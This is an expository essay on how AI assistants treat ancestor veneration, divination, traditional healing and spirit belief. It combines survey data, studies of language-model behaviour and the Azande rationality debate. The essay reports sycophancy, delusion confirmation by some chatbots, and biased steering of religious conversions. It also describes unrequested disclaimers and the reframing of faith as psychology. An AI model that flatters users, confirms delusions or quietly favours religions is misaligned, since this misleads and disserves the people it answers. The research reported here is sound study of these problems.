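# How AI assistants should handle ancestral, spiritual and folk belief practices across cultures

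## The practices and what people ask of assistants

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, is a product that answers people's requests in conversation using a language model, a program that generates text. People ask assistants for help with code and homework. They also ask how to lay out an offering for a dead parent, what a birth chart means for a marriage, whether a herbal tonic is safe, or who might have cursed them. Views on such matters vary widely between cultures, and often just as much within them. A company that offers one assistant worldwide therefore has to decide when the assistant should answer in a practice's own terms and when it should report what the scientific evidence supports.

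### Four practices

Ancestor veneration means honouring dead relatives through rites and offerings. In many traditions, people do this believing that the dead can still help or harm the living. Pew Research Center's *Rituals honoring deceased ancestors vary widely in East and Southeast Asia* (2024) opens with the example of Obon, a Japanese festival during which families light lanterns and look after the family grave.

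Divination is using a technique, such as reading cards or the positions of the planets, to learn something hidden or in the future. In India, many families ask an astrologer to compare a couple's birth charts before they agree to a marriage. A birth chart maps where the planets were when a person was born.

Traditional healing is treatment by remedies, rites or healers from a community's own medical tradition. The World Health Organization (WHO) uses the term "traditional medicine" for much the same thing. One example is jamu, a family of herbal preparations that many people in Indonesia drink daily. UNESCO placed jamu culture on its list of humanity's intangible heritage in 2023, as Wong, Ahn and colleagues (2025) note in *Policy implications of WHO's Global traditional medicine strategy 2025–2034*.

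Spirit belief is the belief that unseen beings or forces exist and can act on people, whether as ghosts, spirits of a place or the power behind a curse. In Ghana, 87% of adults believe that mountains, rivers or trees can have spirits or spiritual energies, according to Pew Research Center's *Believing in Spirits and Life After Death Is Common Around the World* (2025).

The four overlap a good deal. A South African *sangoma*, or diviner-healer, may throw bones to learn which ancestor caused an illness and then prescribe herbs for it.

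### How common they are

Pew Research Center's 2025 report compares answers from adults in 35 countries. The table shows some of the high shares next to shares from richer countries.

| What adults say | High shares | Richer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestors' spirits can help or harm them | South Africa 79%, Ghana 72% | France 40%, United States 36%, Sweden 20% |
| Spells, curses or other magic can influence people's lives | Ghana 87%, Colombia 72% | United States 30%, Sweden and Japan about 20% |
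| Parts of nature can have spirits or spiritual energies | Ghana 87%, India 79% | Sweden 32% |
| They consult a fortune teller or horoscope to see the future | South Africa 47%, India 45% | Hungary 17%, United States 9%, Greece 4% |

These beliefs are less common in Europe and North America, but the share of people who hold them is still well above zero. More than a third of Americans told Pew Research Center that the spirits of ancestors can help or harm them, close to the 35-country median of 38%. Pew also found that 49% of people in Germany who pray daily believe in spells or curses, compared with 24% of those who pray less often.

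More people may practise a rite than hold the beliefs outsiders associate with it. In Japan, 79% of adults had swept or cleaned a family grave in the past year, but only 52% of women and 34% of men think ancestral spirits can affect them. The figures come from separate surveys, but the gap looks too wide to be explained by that. Presumably many people tend the grave out of duty, affection or habit. A user who asks an assistant how to prepare for Obon may hold no belief about spirits, in which case an assistant that disputed such beliefs would be correcting a claim the user hadn't made.

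Religious labels are also a poor guide to what people practise. About 48% of Vietnamese adults claim no religion, yet 96% had burned incense for their ancestors in the previous year, according to the John Templeton Foundation's *East Asians upend a Western understanding of religious life*. Researchers modelled older survey questions on the Abrahamic religions, according to the same article, and so missed much of what people in East Asia do. Religion News Service reports that only 11% of adults in Taiwan call religion very important to them, while 36% say an ancestor's spirit has visited them.

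Wording matters just as much for divination. The 9% of Americans in the table answered a question about trying "to see the future". Pew Research Center's *30% of Americans Consult Astrology, Tarot Cards or Fortune Tellers* omitted that phrase and found that 30% consult at least one of these at least once a year. Twenty per cent of American adults do so mostly for fun and 10% mostly because they find the insights helpful. Only 1% rely on these practices a lot in major decisions, and another 5% rely on them a little. Some groups exceed these averages. Among adults under 30, for example, 17% consult them mainly for insight.

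Figures for traditional healing need the most care. Shyama Kuruvilla, who directs WHO's traditional medicine centre, said in UN News' *Traditional medicine use is now a global reality* (2025) that the vast majority of WHO's member states report that between 40 and 90% of their populations use traditional medicine. These figures come from governments' answers to WHO's questionnaires, and it is unclear how much those answers are based on data rather than impression, as von Schoen-Angerer, Wischnewsky and colleagues (2026) note in *Treatment choices*, a survey of the German population.

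Surveys of individuals mostly give lower numbers. *Distinguishing complementary and alternative medicine* (Heise, Helbing and Kriwy, 2026) used answers from about 44,500 people in 30 countries. In the previous year, 25.1% had seen both a doctor and an alternative, traditional or folk practitioner, and 2.7% had seen only the latter. In India, the figures were 54% and 11%. These figures are probably too low because they leave out people who take remedies at home without visiting a healer. Use for a particular disease is lower still. *Use of traditional medicine for hypertension, diabetes and hypercholesterolaemia*, which covers 71 surveys, reports that about 8% of people with diagnosed high blood pressure used traditional medicine for it, and somewhat more than half of those used traditional medicine alone.

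These practices are also common in rich countries. In an online panel of 4,065 Germans, von Schoen-Angerer and colleagues found that 70% had at some time used traditional, complementary or integrative medicine, and 32% had done so in the past year. *Chronic Pain and Complementary Therapies* reports that about a quarter of people in England use complementary therapies, the most popular being massage, aromatherapy and acupuncture. These categories are broad enough to include both a German who takes a herbal tea for a cold and a Filipino who sees a folk healer and no doctor, though the two would need quite different things from an assistant.

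### What people ask, and who asks

Users make four kinds of request about these practices. They may ask the assistant to *explain* a practice ("Why do families burn paper money for the dead?") or to *perform* one ("Here are my date, time and place of birth. What does my chart say about next year?"). They may also ask it to *advise* on a decision ("My mother's healer gave her a tonic for her blood pressure. Should she take it with her tablets?") or to *judge* a claim ("Can a curse really make someone ill?"). Only a request to judge a claim calls for a verdict, meaning the assistant's own statement of whether a claim is true or a practice works.

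The four kinds of request call for different knowledge. An explanation of paper money can be right or wrong about Chinese custom, whatever one believes about the afterlife. An assistant that performs a reading takes on the astrologer's role, which researchers have begun to study. Advice on the tonic requires knowledge of chemistry and of the mother's other medicines, and a wrong answer could injure her. People rarely say which kind of request they are making. "I dreamed of my grandfather and he looked angry, what does it mean?" could be any of the four.

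Much less is known about who sends such requests. The closest evidence concerns moral advice. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 695 American adults in two preregistered studies, meaning the hypotheses were recorded before data collection. Participants rated how often they seek moral advice from a chatbot, from "never" to "once a day or more", and how often they pray and attend services.

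Zheng and colleagues found that people who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often, even though several religious institutions have warned against doing so. The correlation was 0.31 in the first study and 0.33 in the second, and the relationship held after the researchers controlled for age, education, income, social status and politics. It is modest, accounting for roughly a tenth of the variation between people in how often they asked.

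A general readiness to seek moral advice accounted for the largest part of the link between the two habits. The researchers measured this readiness by averaging over 13 sources that were neither religious nor AI. Seeing chatbots as trusted moral authorities accounted for a smaller part of the link. Zheng and colleagues conclude that religious users consult chatbots alongside their other advisers, not in place of them. That is plausible, but a survey taken at one time cannot establish causes, and some of the overlap may come from people who choose high numbers on any "how often" question.

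The finding is a reason to doubt that devout people avoid assistants, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a Vietnamese family would use one to plan a death anniversary. About 58% of the participants were Christian. Each study included three Buddhists, and the two together included seven Hindus and eight Muslims. The studies also concerned moral advice, which differs from a birth chart or an ancestor rite.

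### Where an assistant's answer comes from

Three things shape how an assistant replies to any of these people. Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. That text includes medical journals, sermons, horoscope columns and articles debunking horoscopes, and far more English than Yoruba or Vietnamese. At this stage, the model can continue a horoscope column as readily as an article debunking it.

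Developers then train the model further on preferred answers. In a common version, people or other models compare two replies to the same request and mark the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to make replies like the preferred one more likely. The raters' judgments therefore influence how the assistant answers questions about curses, even if no one considered that topic during training. This step can also encourage sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, because people tend to rate agreement highly.

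The last influence is the operator, the business or developer that builds a product on the model and gives it standing instructions. The operator of an astrology app may tell the model to speak as an astrologer, while a hospital may tell the same model to keep to clinical guidelines. A question about the mother's tonic could then get rather different answers in the two products.

Together these influences produce an epistemic default, which is the standard of evidence and the worldview an assistant assumes when the user has stated none. For example, a user whose grandmother is dead might write, "My grandmother came to me last night. What did she want?" One assistant may treat the visit as a dream and talk about grief. Another may describe what such a visit means in the family's tradition, and a third may ask the user how they understand it. Each reply rests on an assumption the user did not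 state. Researchers have begun to measure which assumptions current models make.

Scholars also have defaults, which appear even in their definitions. WHO's 2000 guidelines, quoted in *Disciplinary incorporation*, defined traditional medicine as practices rooted in the beliefs and experiences of different cultures, "whether explicable or not", which leaves open whether any of them work. Heise and colleagues, by contrast, define complementary and alternative medicine, in which they include Ayurveda and traditional Chinese medicine, as treatment with no proven effect beyond placebo. Under their definition, a remedy leaves the category once someone proves that it works. Artemisinin, the malaria drug that came out of traditional Chinese knowledge, would count in favour of traditional medicine under the first definition but could not under the second. An assistant that absorbed either definition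 would include a judgement about these practices in its answers even when nobody had asked for one.

The surveys suggest that an assistant can't infer the right default from the user's country or language. In Bangladesh, 47% of Hindus and 17% of Muslims believe that ancestral spirits can help or harm them, and both groups mostly write in Bengali. A guess based on nationality would be wrong about many people and would itself be a kind of stereotype.

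An assistant can go wrong in two directions. If it adds a note to every answer about Qingming, the Chinese tomb-sweeping festival, saying that no evidence supports an afterlife, it treats one culture's assumptions as a condition for getting help and tells users nothing they asked to know. If it goes along with whatever the user seems to believe, it may leave a person with high blood pressure confident in a tonic that does nothing. Flatly correcting users can also be inaccurate. Wong and colleagues report that 101 of 106 states responding to a WHO survey named a lack of research data as a key barrier to developing the field. Many remedies have never been properly tested, so it would be inaccurate to say that they fail.

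Appeals to respect do not settle the matter either. WHO's *Draft global traditional medicine strategy (2025–2034)* (2024) lists evidence, autonomy, culture and Indigenous peoples' rights among nine guiding principles, without ranking them. Under autonomy, it adds that the right to make one's own health decisions "necessitates support for informed choices". On that view, respecting the mother's choice of healer would include telling her what doctors know about the tonic, even though neither she nor her healer raised the question.

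## How language models weigh spiritual and scientific claims

Researchers cannot directly observe how a model weighs spiritual and scientific claims by default, so they infer it from the model's behaviour. Some ask models to rate how credible a claim is. Others collect answers to everyday questions and count the spiritual and scientific claims in them. Ratings are easier to compare, but they are less like what a user would see.

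*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) provides the most detailed ratings. It reports three experiments on six models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. Most people believe in germs because others have told them germs exist, and many believe in ghosts for the same reason. Guan asked whether models apply the same rules to testimony about spirits as to testimony about nature.

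### Whose word counts

One experiment reuses material that Hoogeveen and colleagues showed to 10,195 people in 24 countries. Participants read short, obscure passages of New Age prose, one of which calls the cosmos "an interface between faith and empathy". Each passage was attributed to either a particle physicist or a spiritual leader, and participants rated its credibility from 1 to 7. On average, they rated passages attributed to the scientist 0.64 points higher.

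Guan tested each model in two ways. In one, the instructions described a real participant's country and religious habits, and the model answered as that person. In the other, the model answered as itself. In ten of the twelve resulting conditions, the model rated the spiritual leader as more credible than the scientist. In the other two, the ratings were nearly equal.

Guan then replaced the New Age terms with words from physics, such as "entropy" and "decoherence", leaving the passages just as meaningless. The scientist now scored higher in ten of the twelve conditions, mainly because the spiritual leader's ratings fell. The models seem to have judged whether the speaker suited the vocabulary, whereas people simply gave the scientist more credit. If the models do the same in conversation, they might be more receptive to a remedy described in a healer's terms than to the same remedy described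 in chemical ones.

The experiment used only two passages in each style, so other wording might give a different result. The largest gaps, 4.60 and 3.92 points, are also somewhat suspect. They occurred when Qwen and Llama answered as themselves, and each gave the scientist's New Age passages the lowest possible score every time. Repeating the same few prompts 301 times added very little information.

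Another experiment tested what happens when an expert can't explain a belief. Guan adapted it from Davoodi and Lombrozo's work with a largely Christian American sample. A person believes in something scientific or religious without knowing how it works. They then imagine asking a trusted expert, who shares the belief, how it works and being told either "It's unknown" or "It's a mystery".

After an expert answered "mystery", human participants' confidence fell by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale for their religious beliefs and by 1.13 points for their scientific ones. Models playing those same participants started from similar levels of confidence, but their religious confidence changed less, ranging from a fall of 0.25 points to a rise of 0.09. Their scientific confidence fell by 1.01 to 1.58 points. When Guan asked three of the models the question again without giving an expert's answer,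 their ratings barely changed, so repetition alone does not explain the drop.

Answering as themselves, the models initially gave the religious beliefs average ratings between 2.10 and 3.38, and the scientific ones between 5.48 and 6.07. In a later test, they rated how likely certain statements were to be true, on a scale from 0 to 100. Religious statements such as "God answers prayer" averaged 27 to 45, depending on the model, and scientific ones 77 to 89. Although the models rate religious claims low when speaking for themselves, when speaking for a believer they hold those claims more steadily than real believers do. An assistant could therefore sound sceptical or devout depending on which role a user's wording suggests.

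### The river village

For the third experiment, Guan replaced the scientists and gurus with two men, Oren and Teo, who predict the state of the river each week in an invented village called Harrow. The prompt includes a log of 20 weeks, in which one man was right 18 times and the other 10. One of them then explains a local event, saying, for example, that the summer fever starts in the goat pens or that the spirits of the burial ground send it. The model rates how likely the explanation is to be true, from 0 to 100.

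Guan measured the effect of the forecasting record as the rating a claim received when the good forecaster endorsed it minus its rating when the poor forecaster did. The table shows the results, including those from a version in which spirits exist.

| Model | Natural causes | Spiritual causes | Natural causes, spirits exist | Spiritual causes, spirits exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 25.0 | 4.6 |
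| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 26.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 25.9 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.2 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.3 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 4.4 |

In five models, a good track record raised belief in natural causes by 18 to 30 points but belief in spiritual causes by less than 6. Llama used the track record to judge new river forecasts and little else.

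Some of this gap could arise because spiritual claims started with low ratings, between 0 and 7 when nobody endorsed them. Testimony that doubles the odds of a claim raises its probability from 50% to 67%, but from 5% to only 9.5%. Guan checked for this by converting the ratings to log-odds, a scale on which the same evidence produces the same shift from any starting point. The record still counted for more with natural causes in all six models.

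Guan also tested a prompt telling the model that it had lived in Harrow all its life and that everyone there knows the river, mill and burial ground have spirits. Ratings of unendorsed spiritual claims rose to between 26 and 63, leaving room for a forecaster's good record to raise them further. In Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5, a good record still added only 5 to 9 points, compared with 25 to 27 for natural causes. The gap was smaller in DeepSeek and disappeared in Qwen. Telling the models to accept spirits therefore raised their ratings of spiritual claims, but in most models a forecaster's good record still added little to those ratings.

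That need not be prejudice. Someone who predicts river levels well probably knows the valley, which is a reason to trust him about goat pens but a much weaker reason to trust him about the dead. A villager who believed in spirits might well agree. Sonnet's results fit this reading. In the version where spirits exist, the good forecaster's record added 3.0 points to his spiritual claims when he said he read a marked post in the water, and 14.4 points when he said a river spirit showed him the level.

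Outside that version, crediting the river spirit instead of the post reduced the influence of the man's record on natural claims by roughly 5 to 18 points and barely increased it on spiritual ones, although his forecasts were exactly as accurate in both cases. A model might likewise give less weight to a healer who is good at recognising fevers but credits her ancestors, even on the subject of fevers. In Haiku and Qwen, though, a forecaster who credited plain intuition lost about as much influence or more, so those two models may discount any method that nobody can check.

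The version with spirits both described a different world and asked the model to play a villager, so the models may simply have been playing the part of a believer. Eight pairs of explanations from one invented village are also a small sample of the world's spirit beliefs, and developers have since replaced all six models with newer ones. Most importantly, Guan collected numerical ratings, which don't show what a model would tell a user. A model that rates a spirit's involvement at 5 out of 100 might say so bluntly or might never mention it.

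### Religion in everyday answers

The Consortium for the Evaluation of Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI) has studied language models' written answers. Its researchers come from Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva, four American universities with religious affiliations. According to a podcast from Sinai and Synapses, the idea for the group came from The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, so it has a stake in the subject. But it publishes its scoring instructions in full, which makes its work easier to check.

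Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, gave 27 models 150 questions about topics such as grief, marriage, guilt and purpose. The questions don't mention religion, and 109 of them come from real ChatGPT conversations. A language model checked the answers for any reference to religious ideas, practices or leaders. Only about 8% of answers contained one.

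The researchers also asked 1,125 American adults whether they would expect answers to such questions to mention religion. Depending on the topic, people expected it 45 to 59% of the time and models did so 5 to 16% of the time, according to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith*. For grief and loss, the figures were 59% and 16%.

The difference is large, but these figures probably exaggerate it. Wingate and colleagues started with 343 questions and kept the 150 with the greatest mismatch between people and models. The survey also asked about a conversation "between two ordinary people", not one with an AI assistant. The average rating was around the middle of the scale, which meant "maybe". For the question "How old is the universe?", 65% expected religion in the answer, but many of them would presumably still have been satisfied with 13.8 billion years.

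The scoring may also have been stricter than intended. The paper prints a GPT-5.4 answer that suggests talking to "a therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor" and lists it as containing no religion. Under the published rules, any mention of a religious leader should count.

Wingate and colleagues also describe models as bringing up religion for abstract questions, such as what happens after death, but not for practical ones. The evidence for this pattern is weak, because their results place grief among the topics where models mention religion most, while their discussion places it among those where models mention it least. The overall shortage of references to religion is much better supported than any ranking of topics.

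The consortium's other experiment was about religious conversion. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) told 20 models that a user had belonged to one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another. They covered every ordered pair of 14 religious identities, including atheist and agnostic, which gave 182 conversations per model. A model judge rated each reply from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). A model that treated two religions alike would encourage a move from A to B about as much as a move from B to A.

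No model passed that test. On average, models steered users towards Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, and away from Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. The odds that a model encouraged someone to leave were 58% higher for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholicism, and the odds that it encouraged someone to join were 67% lower. Individual models differed a lot. For instance, Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 disfavoured Buddhism, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured it.

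Israelsen and colleagues do not call every asymmetry a bias. Some religions don't accept converts, and some demand far more of their members than others, so a friend giving honest advice might not treat all conversions alike either. Bias is harder to rule out when models disagree with one another about the same religion.

None of the 14 identities is a folk or indigenous tradition, and Israelsen and colleagues leave those to future research. Research on bias in language models has paid little attention to religion in general. Carty, Fulda and Reade (2026), in *Religious Bias in LLMs is Significantly Understudied*, reviewed more than 12,000 papers in the field, and about two dozen (0.2%) address religion, according to an announcement from Brigham Young University.

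*Detecting Religious Language in Climate Discourse* (2025), one of the few papers to measure anything related to indigenous belief, used a GPT model to mark religious language in writing about the climate. The model recognised the vocabulary of organised religions such as Christianity and Islam but missed terms rooted in indigenous cosmologies and nature-based spirituality. An assistant that missed the same terms might not recognise a question about a river or a mountain as religious. Anyone interested in how models treat ancestor offerings or curses has only this study and an Igbo benchmark, described in the section on testing, and must otherwise extrapolate from Guan's invented spirits and from studies of organised religion.

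### Four ways a default shows itself

Suppose a woman writes, "My father's spirit is restless. What should I offer him?" An assistant may begin with an unrequested disclaimer that no evidence supports the existence of spirits. It may treat her question as a psychological one and discuss unresolved grief. It may suggest looking through old photographs and leave out offerings, though she asked about them. Or it may defer uncritically, declaring that her father is angry and that only an expensive ceremony will calm him. The first three responses replace her view of the world with another, while the last adds claims that the assistant has no basis for.

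Unrequested disclaimers are probably the most familiar of the four to users, but there seems to be no published count of how often they occur. Guan's low ratings for religious and spiritual claims make such disclaimers plausible, but they don't show whether models add them unprompted.

The evidence that models translate spiritual concerns into psychology consists mostly of examples. In the GPT-5.4 answer that mentions a spiritual advisor, the user had admitted to many mistakes over the past year and asked for advice. The model used the language of therapy, suggesting that the user separate guilt from action and watch for "distorted thinking". Wingate and colleagues object that the answer leaves out confession, repentance and absolution, which religions developed for this situation. The advice is sensible, and many religious people would find it useful, but it doesn't quite address the concern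 of a user who thinks of her mistakes as sins.

At the extreme, translating a spiritual belief into scientific terms means treating it as a symptom. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani et al., 2026) tested whether models respond more safely if they first assess whether a user is delusional. The assessment helped when models also had guidance on how to reply, but the models most prone to endorsing delusions were also unreliable at assessing them. An unreliable model could mistake ordinary spiritual language for delusion.

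The same experiment provides the best numbers on uncritical deference. Aquilina and colleagues built 30 fictional users from real case reports and had a language model play them in conversations with six chatbots. Each user had one of three kinds of delusion, including belief in a spiritual or messianic revelation. Each conversation had a matching version with the same distress but no delusion.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of their replies, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and between 53 and 61% for three smaller models. Making the models with higher rates generally more sceptical might reduce these errors, but it could also make them treat ordinary faith as delusion.

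These rates do not apply to ordinary believers. Unlike a person who thinks he is the messiah, a family that feeds its ancestors at New Year shares its belief with a community that also sets limits on it. In the conversion experiment, models showed a milder form of deference, tending to encourage whatever change the user proposed. The exceptions were Anthropic's models, which on average discouraged conversions. Israelsen and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason for the encouragement.

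### Where defaults come from

Researchers have proposed two sources for these patterns: the training text and the later tuning on preferred answers.

One possible explanation for the models' behavior is the text they were trained on. Guan points out that religious authors often treat mystery as fitting or even valuable, whereas scientific authors treat an unexplained mechanism as a problem to solve. Spiritual vocabulary also appears mostly alongside religious speakers. A model that had learned these patterns would behave much as the six models did, without reasoning about evidence. The same behavior appeared in models from five developers, which counts against any explanation based on a single company's tuning.

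Uneven amounts of training text could also explain why models favour some religions. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) describes earlier work in which models staged debates between a Christian, a Hindu, a Muslim and a Jew. The Christian won disproportionately often, whether the debate was in Arabic, English or Russian.

Later tuning is a possible explanation because developers typically train assistants to treat religious belief respectfully and avoid ruling on matters of faith, while holding them to stricter standards on science. An expert who calls a religious matter a mystery might then prompt respect rather than doubt. But Guan notes that models answering as themselves rate religious beliefs low, so tuning can't have made them unwilling to doubt religion in general.

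*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Safety training creates a pattern in a model's internal activity that leads it to refuse harmful requests. Kim and colleagues removed this pattern from three small models and compared their answers before and after. Average agreement with 13 supernatural beliefs rose from 1.20 to 1.63 on a scale from 0 to 3, and belief in God rose from 4.58 to 4.81 on a scale from 1 to 6. Safety training appears to have lowered both, although it was not intended to affect religious belief.

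The shifts are modest, and removing one pattern does not recreate a model that never had safety training. Removal also did not always bring the models closer to people. Before the removal, the models attributed about as much mind to inanimate parts of nature as human participants did, and afterwards they attributed almost twice as much. Kim and colleagues produced larger shifts by amplifying a pattern linked to claims of consciousness. But when Guan tried a similar technique on two other models, they also became more likely to agree that they held a passport, which suggests that the technique makes models more willing to agree with claims about themselves in general.

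Tuning doesn't shift every model in the same direction either. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compares how models handle conflicts between a cultural norm and a personal preference before and after tuning. Tuning made Llama more likely to allow the preference, but made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the norm. This fits the conversion results, in which differences between models, including in how they treated particular religions, accounted for more than a third of the variation in scores. Israelsen and colleagues infer that later tuning plays a crucial role, because they doubt that training text alone would produce such differences. Their inference is reasonable but uncertain, since developers rarely disclose their training text or their tuning.

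Training text and later tuning probably both contribute. The text supplies the associations, and tuning affects which ones remain. The history of religious bias in language models supports this. In 2021, Abid and colleagues found that GPT-3 mentioned violence in 66% of its completions about Muslims, compared with 5 to 15% for other religious groups. Developers then worked on the problem and most of the open hostility disappeared, although later researchers still found traces of it in responses to common Muslim names.

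Wingate told Sinai and Synapses that he suspects nobody did the same for Jehovah's Witnesses, and that negative online commentary about them therefore passed into the models uncorrected. Guan proposes comparing models before and after tuning, which could test this suspicion by showing whether hostility to a particular group was there from the start. If Wingate is right, the practices most at risk are those that developers have not thought to check, which are likely to include folk traditions.

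## Whether there is a neutral standard for judging beliefs

Calling a model's default a bias implies that a fairer one exists. The conversion experiment had a simple test of fairness, which was whether a model treated two religions alike. Nobody can apply that test to a diviner and a doctor, who disagree about what counts as evidence. Anthropologists and philosophers have argued since the 1930s over whether anyone can judge between such people without taking a side. Much of the argument concerns a central African oracle whose operators gave poison to chickens.

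### The poison oracle

The British anthropologist Evans-Pritchard described the oracle in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937). The Azande live around the watershed between the Nile and the Congo. When he stayed with them, they blamed most misfortunes on witchcraft, a harmful power that they thought some people inherited. They recognised ordinary causes too. If a granary fell on someone, a Zande could see that termites had eaten the posts, and witchcraft explained why it fell while that person was under it. The Azande blamed some failures on incompetence, a broken taboo or bad behaviour instead.

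To find out who was responsible, an operator gave a fowl some *benge*, the oracle's poison, while asking a yes-or-no question. He decided beforehand whether the fowl's death would mean yes or no. He then checked the answer on a second fowl, whose death would mean the opposite. In one example, a man asked whether Prince Ndoruma had put bad medicine in the roof of his hut. The fowl died, which meant yes. He then asked whether the oracle had told the truth about Ndoruma, and the second fowl lived, which also meant yes. Azande made every important decision this way and felt lost when European courts made them do without the oracle.

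The oracle often gave answers that conflicted with each other, and sometimes with later events. The Azande had explanations for both. The operator might have used the wrong *benge* or broken a ritual rule, a witch might have interfered, or the question might have had no straight answer. These explanations drew on the same beliefs as the oracle itself, so a failure gave nobody a reason to abandon it. Azande did doubt particular witch-doctors and medicines, but they expressed even those doubts in terms of witchcraft and magic.

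Evans-Pritchard did not think this showed a lack of intelligence. The Azande, he wrote, "reason excellently in the idiom of their beliefs". He pointed out that he knew very little meteorology and attributed rain to physical causes only because everyone around him did. Guan's experiments on testimony start from much the same observation. But Evans-Pritchard also held that scientific ideas agree with objective reality and magical ones don't. On this view, a man who blames witchcraft for his illness and asks an oracle to name the witch is reasoning correctly from a false premise.

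### Winch and his critics

The philosopher Peter Winch (1964), in *Understanding a Primitive Society*, accepted most of this but rejected the claim about objective reality. He argued that a scientist can test a hypothesis against the world only by using methods and terms that other scientists already share. Someone with no training who watches an experiment in advanced physics can't say what the result was. "Agrees with reality" therefore has a clear meaning inside science, but Evans-Pritchard needed a standard that belonged to neither science nor magic to say that science as a whole agrees with reality and magic as a whole does not. He never supplied one, and if he used the standards of science, he assumed what he was trying to prove.

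Winch parodied a passage in which Evans-Pritchard says that Azande fit everything they observe about the oracle into their mystical beliefs. In Winch's version, Europeans fit everything they observe about the oracle into their scientific beliefs, and any argument against their scepticism only confirms it. Winch thought Evans-Pritchard might have accepted the parody as accurate but would have wanted to add that the European is right.

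Winch also believed that Evans-Pritchard had misunderstood the purpose of the oracle, which Azande used to decide what to do. If it warned a man against a journey, he stayed at home, and nobody learned whether the journey would have harmed him. Winch similarly suggested that their crop magic may have been a way of coming to terms with a possible harvest failure, since Azande farmers already took every practical measure they knew. He compared this to a Christian praying "Thy will be done".

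One apparent contradiction tested the two readings. Azande thought that witchcraft passed down the male line and that an autopsy could find it in the intestines. A few positive autopsies should therefore have shown that everyone in a clan was a witch, and a few negative ones should have cleared them all. Azande saw the sense of this argument but didn't draw the conclusion. Winch thought Europeans were mistaken to demand a consistent theory from people who weren't constructing one. French (2011), in *Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande*, defends the Azande on opposite grounds. He treats their beliefs as theoretical and observes that scientists also work with inconsistent theories.

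Winch rejected relativism, the view that a belief is true only relative to a culture, though readers often take him for a relativist. He wrote that people must be able to check their beliefs against something independent of those beliefs. He also thought it fair to call astrology irrational in Europe, because European astrology gets its meaning from a culture whose own astronomy discredits it. That judgment requires cultures with clear borders, and it is hard to say which culture an Indian engineer is acting within when she has an astrologer compare her daughter's birth chart with a suitor's.

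Winch's main opponent was the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. Lukes's *Synopsis of Winch* quotes him as holding that any explanation of why a society considers certain criteria rational begins with the fact that "they are rational". His example was Azande rites for the common welfare. If misfortune followed a rite, the Azande concluded that someone present had harboured evil thoughts, so they never had to admit that a proper rite had failed. MacIntyre thought that one could criticise such a belief only with ideas of effectiveness from science and technology, which the Azande lacked. Winch replied that the Azande had a perfectly good working distinction between the technical and the magical.

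That reply helps Winch less than he supposed, because if Azande could already tell a technique that works from one that doesn't, they shared at least part of a standard with Europeans. Mounce, in an article also titled *Understanding a Primitive Society*, doubts more generally that having its own standards of reason protects a practice from outside criticism. The case of Ndoruma suggests why, since he either put something in the roof or he didn't, and his interest in the answer did not depend on European science.

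### Folk theories and scientific ones

Robin Horton (1967), in *African Traditional Thought and Western Science*, disagreed with Winch's kind of reading. Horton, an anthropologist who lived in Nigeria and had done fieldwork among the Kalabari, thought that traditional African religions were theories, which people used to explain and predict events. A diviner who traces an illness to a spirit and a doctor who traces it to a germ both connect something visible with a hidden cause.

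Horton thought the main difference between traditional and scientific cultures was whether people are aware of alternatives to their theory. He called traditional cultures "closed" because their members could not imagine any other set of beliefs, and scientific cultures "open". He described a sick man who makes the offering a diviner prescribes and does not recover. The man decides that the diviner was a fraud or incompetent and goes to another, who names a different spirit. This may continue until he dies, and neither he nor his neighbours ever count how often such remedies succeed. Scientists make excuses too, and may blame a failed test on dirty apparatus, but they keep count and drop the theory when the failures accumulate.

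The structure of a theory can also protect it from contrary evidence. Among the Kalabari, ancestors, heroes, water spirits and medicine spirits could all cause much the same illnesses, so if an offering to the ancestors failed, a water spirit might have been responsible. If each kind of spirit caused its own disease, a failed offering to the right spirit would count against the theory. Horton thought that divination exists because of this overlap. The diviner can't tell from the symptoms which spirit is at work, and so needs a sign that doesn't depend on them.

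Horton saw some value in the traditional theories. Many of them connect illness with quarrels among kin, and he thought Western medicine was only beginning to recognise how real that connection was. He also conceded that the ordinary Westerner is "rarely more 'open' or scientific" than an African villager, since both accept what their experts tell them.

African philosophers have criticised Horton on several grounds. Keita, in *Horton Revisited*, accepts the likeness to science for empirical and metaphysical thought but not for religious expression. The most influential objection came from the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu. *Wiredu on how not to Compare African Thought with Western Thought* (2014) summarises his argument that every culture has both traditional, non-scientific thought and theoretical or scientific thought. Anthropologists compared traditional thought in Africa with scientific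 thought in the West, then reported the difference between folk belief and science as a difference between Africans and Europeans. A fair comparison would set a Ghanaian's fear of curses beside an American's belief in horoscopes, and a Ghanaian epidemiologist beside an American one.

An assistant makes the same mistake if it treats an American's tarot reading as harmless fun but a Ghanaian's protective charm as a misconception. Each answer may look scientific by itself, but the assistant is applying two standards.

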